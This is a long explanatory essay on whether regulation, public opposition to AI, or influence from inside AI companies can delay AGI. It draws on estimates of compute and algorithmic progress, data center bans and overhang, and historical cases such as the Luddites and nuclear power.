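# Can Regulation or Anti-AI Politics Slow AGI, and Should Those Who Want Delay Join Them?

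## What it means to slow AGI, and the three ways people try

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary slightly. *Principles for the AGI Race*, by former OpenAI researcher Saunders, defines it as a system roughly able to do most things a human can do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as the level at which machines outperform people on most tasks.

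Several companies are trying to build AGI. Some people want it to arrive later or not at all because they think nobody will be able to control it. They can press governments for rules, join the public opposition to AI, or seek positions where they can hold the work back themselves. Whether any of this slows AGI is partly a question of fact, but much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "slow".

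Training builds a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model for users. Both need compute, the computing power of specialized chips in data centers, and so do the experiments researchers run to look for better ways to train models. Frontier development is the research and training that produce the most capable models at a given time. Its most expensive stage is pretraining. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model develops its foundational abilities.

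### What counts as slowing

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, wrote an essay on the subject that people still argue over. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counted three different things as slowing dangerous AI:

- Progress in AI as a whole gets slower, as it would if funding fell.
- People and money move out of work that leads more directly to dangerous systems and into other work.
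- A category of work stops until there is strong confidence that it is safe.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought this was too broad. In a comment under peterhartree's forum post *Katja Grace* (2022), he suggested that slowing AI should mean reducing the rate at which the world's AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. By that definition, a company that agrees to release its models more carefully has not slowed AI unless its next model also comes later.

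Another commenter asked whether careful release would do that, since a company that sells less has less to spend on the next model. Brundage answered that chips had become cheaper mostly for reasons unrelated to the most powerful models, such as video games, and that a lab like DeepMind did not depend on immediate revenue from its best systems. He added that this might change, and it probably has. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market debut on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A rule that hurt its sales would presumably make it harder to raise that much again.

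Brundage's narrower sense is the one relevant to AGI. It also suggests measuring a delay by how much later a given level of capability arrives than it would have without the restriction. Every estimate is arguable because nobody can observe the world without the restriction. A delay can also be shorter than the pause that caused it. If a company stops for two months and later makes up one month of that time, it has delayed its model by one month.

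Delay also differs from permanent prevention. A halt of Grace's third kind could last forever if some systems turned out to be inherently unsafe, but she expects most delay to be finite. She allows that huge efforts might delay AGI by only a couple of years, but thinks even that could be very valuable. Safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020. Permanent prevention requires much more, because the restriction has to hold against every later developer, with cheaper chips and better-known methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes, holds that even if every leading developer refrained from building AGI, weaker ones would eventually build it unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

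### Slower models and slower use

A rule can keep a model from customers without delaying development of the next one. In the 2023 Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace distinguished slowing the start of training runs from slowing releases. She worried that holding back only AI's consequences while the underlying systems kept improving could make matters worse. Releases let people see what is already possible and become suitably worried. If companies withhold several models in a row, the public sees all the improvement at once.

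Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, would let the government block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. A company could not sell a blocked model, but unless the law also covered internal use, it could still use the model to help design its successor. The Indian Express reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 and found that unreleased internal models were behind much of the company's recent acceleration. A ban on releases would not have stopped Anthropic from using those models.

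In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days in which a developer could not use a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones, according to UA.News. That would slow work on the next model while leaving customers free to use the current one.

Slowing frontier AI development would do little to slow the spread of AI through ordinary workplaces, at least for some years. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88 percent of organizations reported using AI for at least one business function in 2025, and an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 percent of working hours by that August. Most corporate customers do not use the newest models, as the software executive Maya Mikhailov points out in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown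 Won't Slow Adoption*. Someone who objects to AI at work could therefore notice hardly any difference if frontier development stopped, which makes it harder to build an alliance around a shared call to "slow" AI.

### Three routes

Regulation means rules with the force of law. The European Union's AI Act already imposes some on frontier developers, including a duty to report serious incidents. That duty gives officials information, often incomplete, but does not stop training runs. OpenAI, for example, did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and chip export controls, the measures safety advocates had mostly pursued until then, "are not enough". He and others now propose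 laws that would directly restrain training or internal use.

Popular opposition covers protest, local campaigns and voting against AI or its infrastructure, whatever the motive. The most familiar current example is residents fighting a planned data center. They may care about electricity bills or noise and never have heard of AGI, but if they stop the data center, it won't supply any compute. Grace tentatively expects that such opposition needs little understanding of its target. Many people disliked genetic engineering without knowing how it worked, and their dislike held it back. She leaves open whether a developer blocked in one county would build in the next.

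Influence-seeking means gaining jobs, access, money or office to steer AI decisions from within. Anthropic is the largest example. Safety researchers who left OpenAI founded it as a more careful alternative, and on November 30, 2026 Amodei announced that it would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Skeptics question whether outsiders can verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

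The routes overlap. Amodei, an insider, used the same essay to ask Congress for a law, and politicians are more likely to listen to him if voters already distrust AI.

### The word Luddite

People who try to slow AGI can expect to be called Luddites. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. The first attack under the name "Ludd" took place on March 11, 1811, in the Nottinghamshire village of Arnold. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) reports that knitters there smashed the wide frames in a workshop. Their supposed commander, Ned Ludd, probably never existed, as Christopher Klein writes for History.com.

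The Luddites objected to employers using wide frames to make cheap material for badly made stockings, and to their hiring workers who had not completed the seven-year apprenticeship the law required. In Yorkshire the most active Luddites were croppers, who trimmed woolen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds and stood to lose their trade to the shearing frame. War had also closed export markets, and food had become expensive. Binfield does not think machines were the main cause of the unrest; angry people attacked them because they were within reach. The movement ended when the government lifted the trade restrictions and sent in soldiers and spies, while some employers made concessions on wages and food prices fell a little.

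Most people remember almost none of this. DJangi (2025) notes in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* that "Luddite" has become shorthand for technophobe. Sherwood (2023) writes in *Luddites Destroy Industrial Machines* that people remember the movement as a model of futile opposition to progress.

That is why many people who want AGI delayed reject the word "Luddite". Many of them like technology and object only to one part of it. Grace says that leaving AGI out of one's technological utopia is about as Luddite as leaving out radioactive toothpaste. The label also has a practical drawback. Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, feared that a campaign for regulation would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Others gladly call themselves Luddites, though Mental Floss finds that they often want a simpler, less connected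 life more than they fear for their jobs. Binfield thinks it is a mistake to use the word outside its historical context. If it fits anyone in the current debate, it fits an illustrator whose fees are falling better than someone worried about extinction.

### How the debate began

In 2022 few people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, were trying to slow AI down. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why that August, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. His title imagines a world in which oil companies and Greenpeace go to the same parties, which was roughly how AI companies and safety researchers lived. Safety proponents had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander accepted that heavy rules can stop an industry, and he named American restrictions on nuclear power as a case. He still came down against turning on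 the companies, and gave these reasons:

1. Public shaming would hurt the companies most capable of feeling shame. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic slowed down, the lead would pass to firms just behind them that cared less about safety.
2. American regulation might slow every American company, but it would not bind China. An agreement with China was possible in principle and sounded "really hard".
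3. Safety researchers would lose their friends. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them access to the latest models and were willing to discuss shared precautions. AI researchers at large might come to see the safety field as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Alexander illustrated the race objection by asking whether one would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He said he had made up the dates, and that the true gap might be 2030 versus 2060, long enough for safety methods to be transformed. The length of the delay matters a great deal, because accepting a careless developer in exchange for four extra years looks like a bad trade, but for thirty years it might be a very good one.

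Grace replied to these and many other objections in December 2022. She was most bothered that people had dismissed the idea of slowing AI before examining it. They would devote decades to designing a safe superintelligence, an absurdly ambitious project, but would not even consider slowing AI because it would involve coordinating many people. She argued that restraint is ordinary, since worries about safety or ethics hold back many valuable technologies, including human cloning, and that coordination does not always require a treaty. Whole societies avoid things because everyone can see that they are harmful, or because doing them brings disgrace.

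If AGI is likely to kill even those who build it first, a rival's haste is no reason to hurry. She also did not accept that asking for caution betrayed friends in the labs, because those researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and people with no ties to the labs could do the campaigning.

Her essay makes a stronger case that slowing deserves thought than that it would work. She admitted this, and said she could go either way on whether near-term attempts were a good idea. She suspected that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would bring "a decent slow-down", but conceded that she had little evidence. Events since then have partly tested that guess. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow its capability gains, though in 2023 he had thought such proposals made little sense. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed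 him, as Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported. OpenAI has also paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

### What a few months are worth in 2026

The leaders' agreement came while development was speeding up. On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of eleven weeks of work on Anthropic. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI itself. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index. The company also redacted a lot of the report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder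 Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic now does in six weeks what used to take it about eleven. Postponing pretraining will probably set it back by less than that, because smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. Amodei nonetheless called six weeks "substantial", because only a few months usually separate the American companies from one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, WPXI reported. On those figures, a delay of a few months could erase a single company's lead over its American rivals, and a year's delay across the United States could erase the country's lead over China if Chinese developers kept going. In September Amodei had said that an additional year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if developers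 used the time to make the systems safe, but even one year is as long as the American lead over China usually gets, by his estimate.

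## How a restriction turns into a delay

How long a restriction delays developers depends on which resource they lose and how well they can substitute for it. A developer that loses one data center can look for another site. If a law blocks all new data centers, the developer has to get more out of the chips it already owns.

### What developers can replace

Frontier development uses compute, data, researchers, capital and algorithms, which are the methods for designing and training a model. Better algorithms get the same result from less compute, so people often count progress in algorithms as if it were extra chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms make a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as useful each year. This estimate is very loose, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 2 to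 37.

Blocking data centers would achieve little if better algorithms could fully replace chips, but the experiments that lead to those algorithms need chips too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expects slower growth in compute to mean fewer or smaller experiments, and therefore fewer discoveries. It is hard to say how many fewer. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives researchers' labor about two-thirds of the weight in producing new algorithms and experimental compute about one-third. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a company that lost half its experimental compute could make up for it with about 40 percent more researchers. This probably doesn't hold for large losses, since at some point the new researchers would have no compute for their experiments.

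AI systems now do part of the researchers' work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted substantial automation of AI research once models could handle tasks that take people tens of hours, and METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. These systems run on chips, so a company that relies on them heavily loses research labor when it loses compute. The same systems may also help the company find ways to train models with less compute, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

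Compute is an imperfect substitute for data, since extra compute seems to help less when the data does not grow in proportion. Whitfill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models of different sizes and found that the gains from extra compute leveled off somewhat among the largest models. One possible reason is that the small and large models learned from the same body of text, so the ratio of data to model size fell as the models grew. When the researchers corrected for this, the results were closer to a straight line.

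Every project needs capital, so a loss of confidence among investors can affect all of them at once. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, discuss a market crash in November 2026 that wiped out some $3 trillion. Some people blamed the midterm elections and the regulation they expected to follow. MacCarthy and Klaus think investors were mostly reacting to overinvestment, and they cite an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Some developers could still raise money, as Anthropic did with its $81 billion the same month.

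Restrictions can also make investment less attractive without stopping any project outright. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay in opening would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. That loss could make a marginal project not worth building, but a developer that expects large profits would probably accept it.

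### From lost compute to lost time

The simplest way to turn these losses into time is to multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. The product is effective compute, and in the simple model capability rises with its logarithm:

capability = a + b × log(C × A)

C is the amount of physical compute, A is how much a unit of compute accomplishes compared with what it accomplished at some starting date, and a and b are constants. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of C adds the same amount of capability, whether a developer goes from 1,000 chips to 2,000 or from one million to two million. Doubling A adds as much capability as doubling C.

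Whitfill and colleagues tested a model closely related to this one. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a person would need. They looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers varied the amount of compute but kept the algorithms nearly constant. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude. They estimate that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long. They do not consider this decisive, because they had only two families and saw some flattening.

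Suppose, purely for illustration, that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. If a law stops all growth in physical compute for one year while algorithms improve as before, effective compute only triples that year and ends at a third of what it would have been. Once ninefold annual growth resumes, developers need six months to make up that factor of three, so the year-long freeze has delayed them by six months.

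If scarce compute also halves algorithmic progress, efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 3. The shortfall is then a factor of 5.2, and the delay is nine months. The delay would reach the full twelve months only if algorithmic progress also stopped.

A state ban is much weaker. If developers start the year with 1 unit of compute and plan to end it with 3, they plan to add 2. The ban blocks 5 percent of those additions, or 0.1 units, and developers rebuild half of that elsewhere. They finish the year with 2.95 units instead of 3, and at ninefold annual growth they make up the difference in about three days.

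| What happens for one year | Compute at year's end, against a planned 3 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All compute growth stops, and algorithmic progress halves | 1 | 9 months |
| All compute growth stops, and algorithms improve as usual | 1 | 6 months |
| Developers lose half of planned additions | 2 | about 10 weeks |
| Developers lose a quarter of planned additions | 2.5 | about 1 month |
| A state blocks 5 percent, and nobody rebuilds it | 2.9 | about 6 days |
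| A state blocks 5 percent, and developers rebuild half elsewhere | 2.95 | about 3 days |

That developers rebuild half is a guess, but restricted work certainly does move elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that a project moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. The institute favors a temporary national ban partly for this reason. As more states join a ban, fewer places remain for the projects they turn away, so ten states acting together should achieve more than ten times as much as one.

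MacCarthy and Klaus cite one estimate that 41 percent of planned data center capacity is in states that back a pause, and another that half of proposed additions across the United States are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. A vulnerable project may still go ahead. If half of all additions disappeared for a year and developers replaced none of them, the delay in the illustration would be about ten weeks, assuming no damage to algorithmic research.

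The faster algorithms improve without new chips, the less delay a restriction on chips causes. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute grew about 2.2 times a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve 3.5 times a year. Together, these figures imply that a complete one-year freeze would cause a delay of a little under five months. Across the confidence interval for the algorithms estimate, the delay would range from about two months to about six and a half.

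### Days or hours

Even three days may be an overestimate. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but thinks most complaints about data centers are mistaken, reports computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Narayanan's figure assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. On the same assumption, the illustration above gives almost six days.

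Masley does not give the calculation behind the estimate, but a difference in the state's share could explain the gap. In the illustration, a delay of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to a loss of 0.2 to 0.4 percent of a year's additions, far below the 5 percent assumed above. If all fifty states had equal shares, each would have 2 percent, but the relevant share could be much smaller because most data centers in a typical state may have little to do with frontier development. Masley thinks frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local block that has affected one. If a state had 2 percent of all new data centers but only 0.2 percent of the new compute for frontier development, its ban would cause a delay of about 5 hours.

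Either way, the delay from a single state is less than a week. A ban that covered one of the dozen campuses would cause a longer delay.

Masley concludes that restrictions on new data centers mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users without stopping the training runs he fears. MacCarthy and Klaus expect nearly the reverse. They think scarce compute will make it too expensive to keep training larger models, so developers will concentrate on inference, which brings in the revenue. They argue that most business customers do not need anything better than existing models. Spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools.

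Developers decide for themselves which use of their chips to cut, so much depends on who is right. Epoch AI thought that even if total compute grew more slowly, developers might continue to scale up training fivefold a year for another year or two by giving it a larger share. They also have a newer reason to protect research. If unreleased models speed up the development of their successors, as METR found at Anthropic, a developer that gives its research chips to customers falls behind its rivals. A company that needs cash after a market crash might do it anyway. For a ban of a year or so, Masley's prediction seems more likely, at least for companies with enough money to wait.

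### Projects already under way

A ban on new construction leaves existing data centers running and usually allows half-built ones to be finished. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* says the current moratoriums are unlikely to slow projects already under way. The shortage therefore comes some time after the ban, depending on how long the blocked projects would have taken to build.

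Epoch AI calls the time between planning a project and using the result its lead time, and estimates it for different sizes of investment:

| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
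| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Suppose a one-year national ban on new construction begins in January 2027, and every data center takes two years to build. Data centers begun in 2025 and 2026 still open on time in 2027 and 2028, and the ban prevents only the openings that would have come in 2029. The delays in the illustration therefore apply only to capabilities that would have arrived in 2029 or later. The ban would not delay AGI if it were due in 2028, but could have its full effect if AGI were due in 2035.

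Lead times for data centers vary a lot. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's planned Hyperion site will take four to five years. Developers can also shorten the delay by applying for permits before a ban ends.

Many projects are late even without a restriction. According to *Anthropic’s claims for Claude Mythos raise questions*, the geospatial company SynMax judged from satellite images that roughly 40 percent of American AI data center projects may be behind schedule. If a project was going to open a year late because it lacked electricity, a one-year ban over the same period may add no further delay. If chips are scarcer than buildings, the chips intended for a blocked site can go to another.

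This is a reason to restrict whatever is scarcest and hardest to move. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who founded the group Evitable, says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that stopping AI requires targeting the chips. Far fewer organizations are involved in supplying chips than in issuing data center permits. Epoch AI notes that the newest chipmaking equipment comes largely from one company, ASML, and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. A limit on chip production would affect data centers in every county and country that depends on the restricted factories.

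It would still leave developers with the chips they already own. A rule that has to work within weeks must restrict how they use those chips, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Longer lead times could slow AI without any new law. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, because developers move from buying chips to building data centers and then to building factories. Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute. If that had grown 2.2 times a year, the company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, Epoch AI expected such a cluster around 2035, though it acknowledged that a determined government program might shorten the wait.

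Whitfill and colleagues worked out what slower growth in compute would do to AI capabilities. Their argument starts with the assumption that time horizon depends on effective compute. They then assume that progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments, and that new ideas may become harder to find as the easier ones run out. Over time, algorithms can then keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. Since both sources of progress depend on compute, they reach a simple rule:

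growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research and training compute

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. This effect is more severe than in the one-year freeze illustration because it describes the long run. In the first year of a freeze, researchers can still use existing chips to find new methods. If the freeze continued for many years, their progress would gradually slow as ideas became harder to find.

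The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with slower compute growth. At 80 percent reliability, the slowdown would delay the same milestone by seven years. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the remaining progress has to happen after growth slows.

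The seven-year estimate depends heavily on the assumption that only compute limits research. Adding human labor to the model makes only a small difference, with halved compute growth reducing time horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. A bigger problem is that the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. METR's finding at Anthropic makes that assumption harder to defend than it was in 2025, although it does not prove that the acceleration could continue without more compute. The estimate could also be too low. If each additional increase in compute yields less than the last, slower compute growth causes a longer delay, and in one version of the forecast the delay to a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability rises from two years to seven.

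A lasting change in the growth rate has a far larger effect than a single setback. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an example that starts from OpenAI's o1 model, which had a 39-minute time horizon. At one doubling every 218 days, reaching a one-month horizon takes roughly eight doublings, or about 4.8 years. A one-time halving of the horizon would add 218 days, while halving the growth rate would add another 4.8 years. Most local bans are small, one-time setbacks. A permanent cap on how fast developers may add compute would change the growth rate, so it could cause delays of years. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that developers would offset part of any slowdown by investing more in algorithms.

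### Whether developers catch up afterwards

An overhang is unused capacity, such as chips or ideas, that builds up during a restriction and allows fast catch-up when it ends. Grace includes related arguments in her list of common objections to slowing AI. One is that faster work now makes progress smoother, and another is that it may force later progress to be correspondingly slower. Applied to a temporary restriction, the argument goes like this:

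1. Chips, money or ideas keep accumulating while the restriction lasts.
2. They are still useful when it ends.
3. Developers can put all of them to work quickly.
4. Capability therefore jumps to about where it would have been, and the restriction has bought little time.
5. A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over a longer period, because people have less time to notice problems and respond.

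Whether chips accumulate depends on what the law restricts. If it bans only large training runs, factories continue to make chips and developers can install them to serve customers. Developers can then switch those chips to training as soon as the ban ends. If the law stops data center construction, developers may stockpile some chips, but they still need data centers to run them in. If it limits chip production, little hardware can accumulate. A training ban takes effect soonest, but it risks the largest hardware overhang.

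Researchers can keep accumulating ideas under all of these laws, but an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model. Epoch AI points out that developers benefit from knowing how well an algorithm scales before they begin a much larger run. If they come out of a long ban with many untested methods, they will have to try some of them one after another, and extra money will do little to speed this up. This is the best reason to expect that developers would not fully catch up after a ban.

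Suppose again that compute and algorithmic efficiency normally triple each year. A one-year ban stops large training runs and halves algorithmic progress, but developers continue to install chips as planned. When the ban ends, they have as much compute as they would have had without it, and only their algorithms are behind. At the normal pace of progress, that gap amounts to a three-month delay. Without the accumulated chips, the delay would have been nine months, so the overhang cancels two-thirds of it.

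It has canceled much less of the delay for capabilities that would have arrived during the ban. A model due one month after the ban began would come at least eleven months late. Those eleven months matter to someone who expects AGI within the year, and the three that remain matter to someone who expects it in ten years.

Developers could make up even those three months if they grew faster than usual afterwards, perhaps because investors had money waiting. The industry has never stopped long enough for anyone to measure this. Nearly complete catch-up seems plausible after a pause of a few weeks, like Anthropic's, since developers can reorder their work, but it seems unlikely after a year or more, because too many steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

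A restriction might delay AGI by three months and still leave people worse off if a year's worth of progress then arrived in a few weeks, depending on how they used the extra time. Grace's list also includes the argument that safety work is most useful just before a dangerous system exists, so developers should get as close as they can, then stop and do the work. This argument for pausing later requires developers to recognize when they are close and to stop when the next model is most valuable to them.

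### The software around the model

Another objection is that a moratorium on data centers would not stop developers from improving the software around a model. They can improve its harness, the program that lets it run commands, read files and try again after an error. They can also write better instructions for the model or add automatic checks on its answers. These changes can make an existing model much more useful without any new training, and many of them are ordinary code or text files, which a government could hardly ban.

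Anyone can still write this software under a moratorium, but using and improving it takes compute. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem half the time, and a program can reliably recognize a correct answer. If failures are independent, the success rate rises to 75 percent with two attempts and 94 percent with four, but each extra attempt uses more inference. To compare a hundred versions of a harness, developers have to run the model on many tasks for each version. Scarce compute makes all of this more expensive, though it still costs far less than training a new frontier model.

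People who make this objection also tend to treat all progress during a moratorium as a result of it. Developers would have improved their harnesses anyway, and improvements they would have made without the moratorium do not shorten the delay. In the illustration, algorithms keep tripling in efficiency throughout the freeze, and the delay is still six months. Software work shortens the delay only to the extent that scarcity leads developers to do more of it. They probably would do somewhat more, since researchers who cannot get more chips have a strong reason to make better use of the ones they have.

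The objection is much stronger against the hope of preventing AGI permanently. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for ten years, fewer than two chips could do the work that required 100,000 at the start. Even at half that rate, about 400 would be enough. Progress might well run out before then, particularly if researchers could not run large experiments. But a fixed limit on the size of data centers or training runs would become less effective each year, and regulators who wanted to keep AGI out of reach would have to keep lowering it.

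## Technologies that regulators or protest slowed before

Regulation and protest have delayed other technologies, sometimes for decades, and those cases are the main evidence against the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Many of the cited examples are weak evidence because hardly anyone wanted the technology in the first place. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes more informative cases, in which people had a strong incentive to develop or use something but still refused or hesitated.

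### The English machine-breakers

Whether machine-breaking slowed the adoption of machines depended on the machine and the place. It could hardly have slowed adoption in Nottinghamshire, because the wide frames had long been used for other goods and the dispute was mostly about wages and quality. After the first attacks in March 1811, employers there recommended returning to the old rates of pay, and the agreement seems to have lasted through the summer.

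Yorkshire is a better test. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, powered machines for finishing woolen cloth had existed since the mid-eighteenth century, but skilled workers and the owners of small shops had blocked them. An old statute also banned one of these machines, the gig mill, until 1809, when Parliament repealed the laws regulating the trade. Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, thinks shearing frames spread slowly partly because of fear of retaliation. The frames had appeared around Huddersfield by 1803, but few manufacturers installed them on a large scale before 1809. Then trade slumped, and small workshops had to buy frames to compete.

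The croppers started breaking into small workshops in February 1812. By early April most of the small owners had taken down their frames or had them smashed, but the richer owners of the big mills kept theirs. At Rawfolds, William Cartwright put up a stone breastwork at the windows and had soldiers sleep in the mill. When the croppers attacked in April, he and the soldiers drove them off, and two of the attackers died. Randall points out that the croppers were left in an impossible position, since small workshops still had to match the mills' prices.

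The state ended the campaign. DJangi puts the force at about 12,000 troops, and Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, notes that this was more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Machine-breaking became a capital offense, and in January 1813 a commission at York sentenced 17 Luddites to hang. Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers* reports that few croppers could find work by the 1820s. The violence of 1812 therefore gained the croppers at most ten years. The earlier resistance, which had the law and many small employers on its side, had lasted about half a century.

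Elsewhere, protest did delay machines locally. Wiltshire shearmen attacked mills in 1802, and Hobsbawm cites an 1816 petition claiming that Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war and complaining that they were now multiplying. He thought the most effective machine-breakers were the farm laborers of the "Captain Swing" riots, which began in 1830. Threshing machines had taken away much of their winter work, and he believed the machines never returned on anything like the old scale.

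Voth and Caprettini tested this in *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), using newspaper advertisements that mentioned farm machinery. In the two decades after the riots, a parish at an average distance from the nearest machine-breaking adopted 42 percent more labor-saving machines than a parish where it had happened, and had about a third more inventors who took out patents. These figures come from a working paper, and the published article of the same title (2020) leaves them out of its conclusions. The advertisements also miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever had an advertisement that mentioned one. Some riot areas may simply have bought their machines earlier, and Voth and Caprettini adjust for this using the same incomplete advertisements.

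Farmers may not have minded losing their threshing machines much. In Hindon, Wiltshire, some left them in the open for the crowd to destroy, and the government rebuked magistrates who advised farmers to stop using them. A farmer who replaced his laborers in winter still had to help support them through the local poor rates, so the machine may have saved him little. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can separate the effect of the riots from employers' reluctance to use the machines, a reluctance that AI developers don't share about their own technology.

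Engineering limits can also cause delays that get credited to protest. After a Manchester factory with power looms burned down in suspicious circumstances in 1791, weavers saw little of the machines for twenty years. But Randall notes that a power loom for coarse cloth only became economical around 1811.

### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power could challenge plants in court and in licensing proceedings. In the United States, a court ruled in 1971 that the regulator had to weigh the environmental effects of each plant, and safety requirements multiplied over the following decade. Utilities often had to change a plant's design after construction had started. Plants that would once have taken about six years took more than ten, and high interest rates made each year of delay very expensive.

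Local opponents could add to the delay or even stop a finished plant. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the county government refused to help plan for an evacuation. The utility completed the reactor in the 1980s for nearly $6 billion but never ran it commercially.

American utilities canceled more than a hundred reactors they had ordered. A lot of the cancellations came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which many people blame for them, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Regulation, protest, bad management and weak demand all made the plants less attractive, and it is hard to say how much of the delay each one caused. No reactor on which construction began after 1978 entered service in the United States until 2023, when one opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. That reactor and its twin opened about seven years late and together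 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

Other countries went very different ways with much the same technology:

| Country | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 50.5 percent voted against nuclear power in a 1978 referendum | A finished plant never opened |
| Italy | Voters turned against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl | The last reactors closed in 1990 |
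| Germany | Decades of protest, then a government decision after Fukushima in 2011 | The last reactors closed in April 2023 |
| United States | Stricter licensing, rising costs and weak demand | About 19 percent of electricity is nuclear |
| France | A state utility built standard designs from the 1970s on | Roughly two-thirds of electricity is nuclear |
| South Korea | Repeated construction of similar reactors | Building costs fell over several decades |

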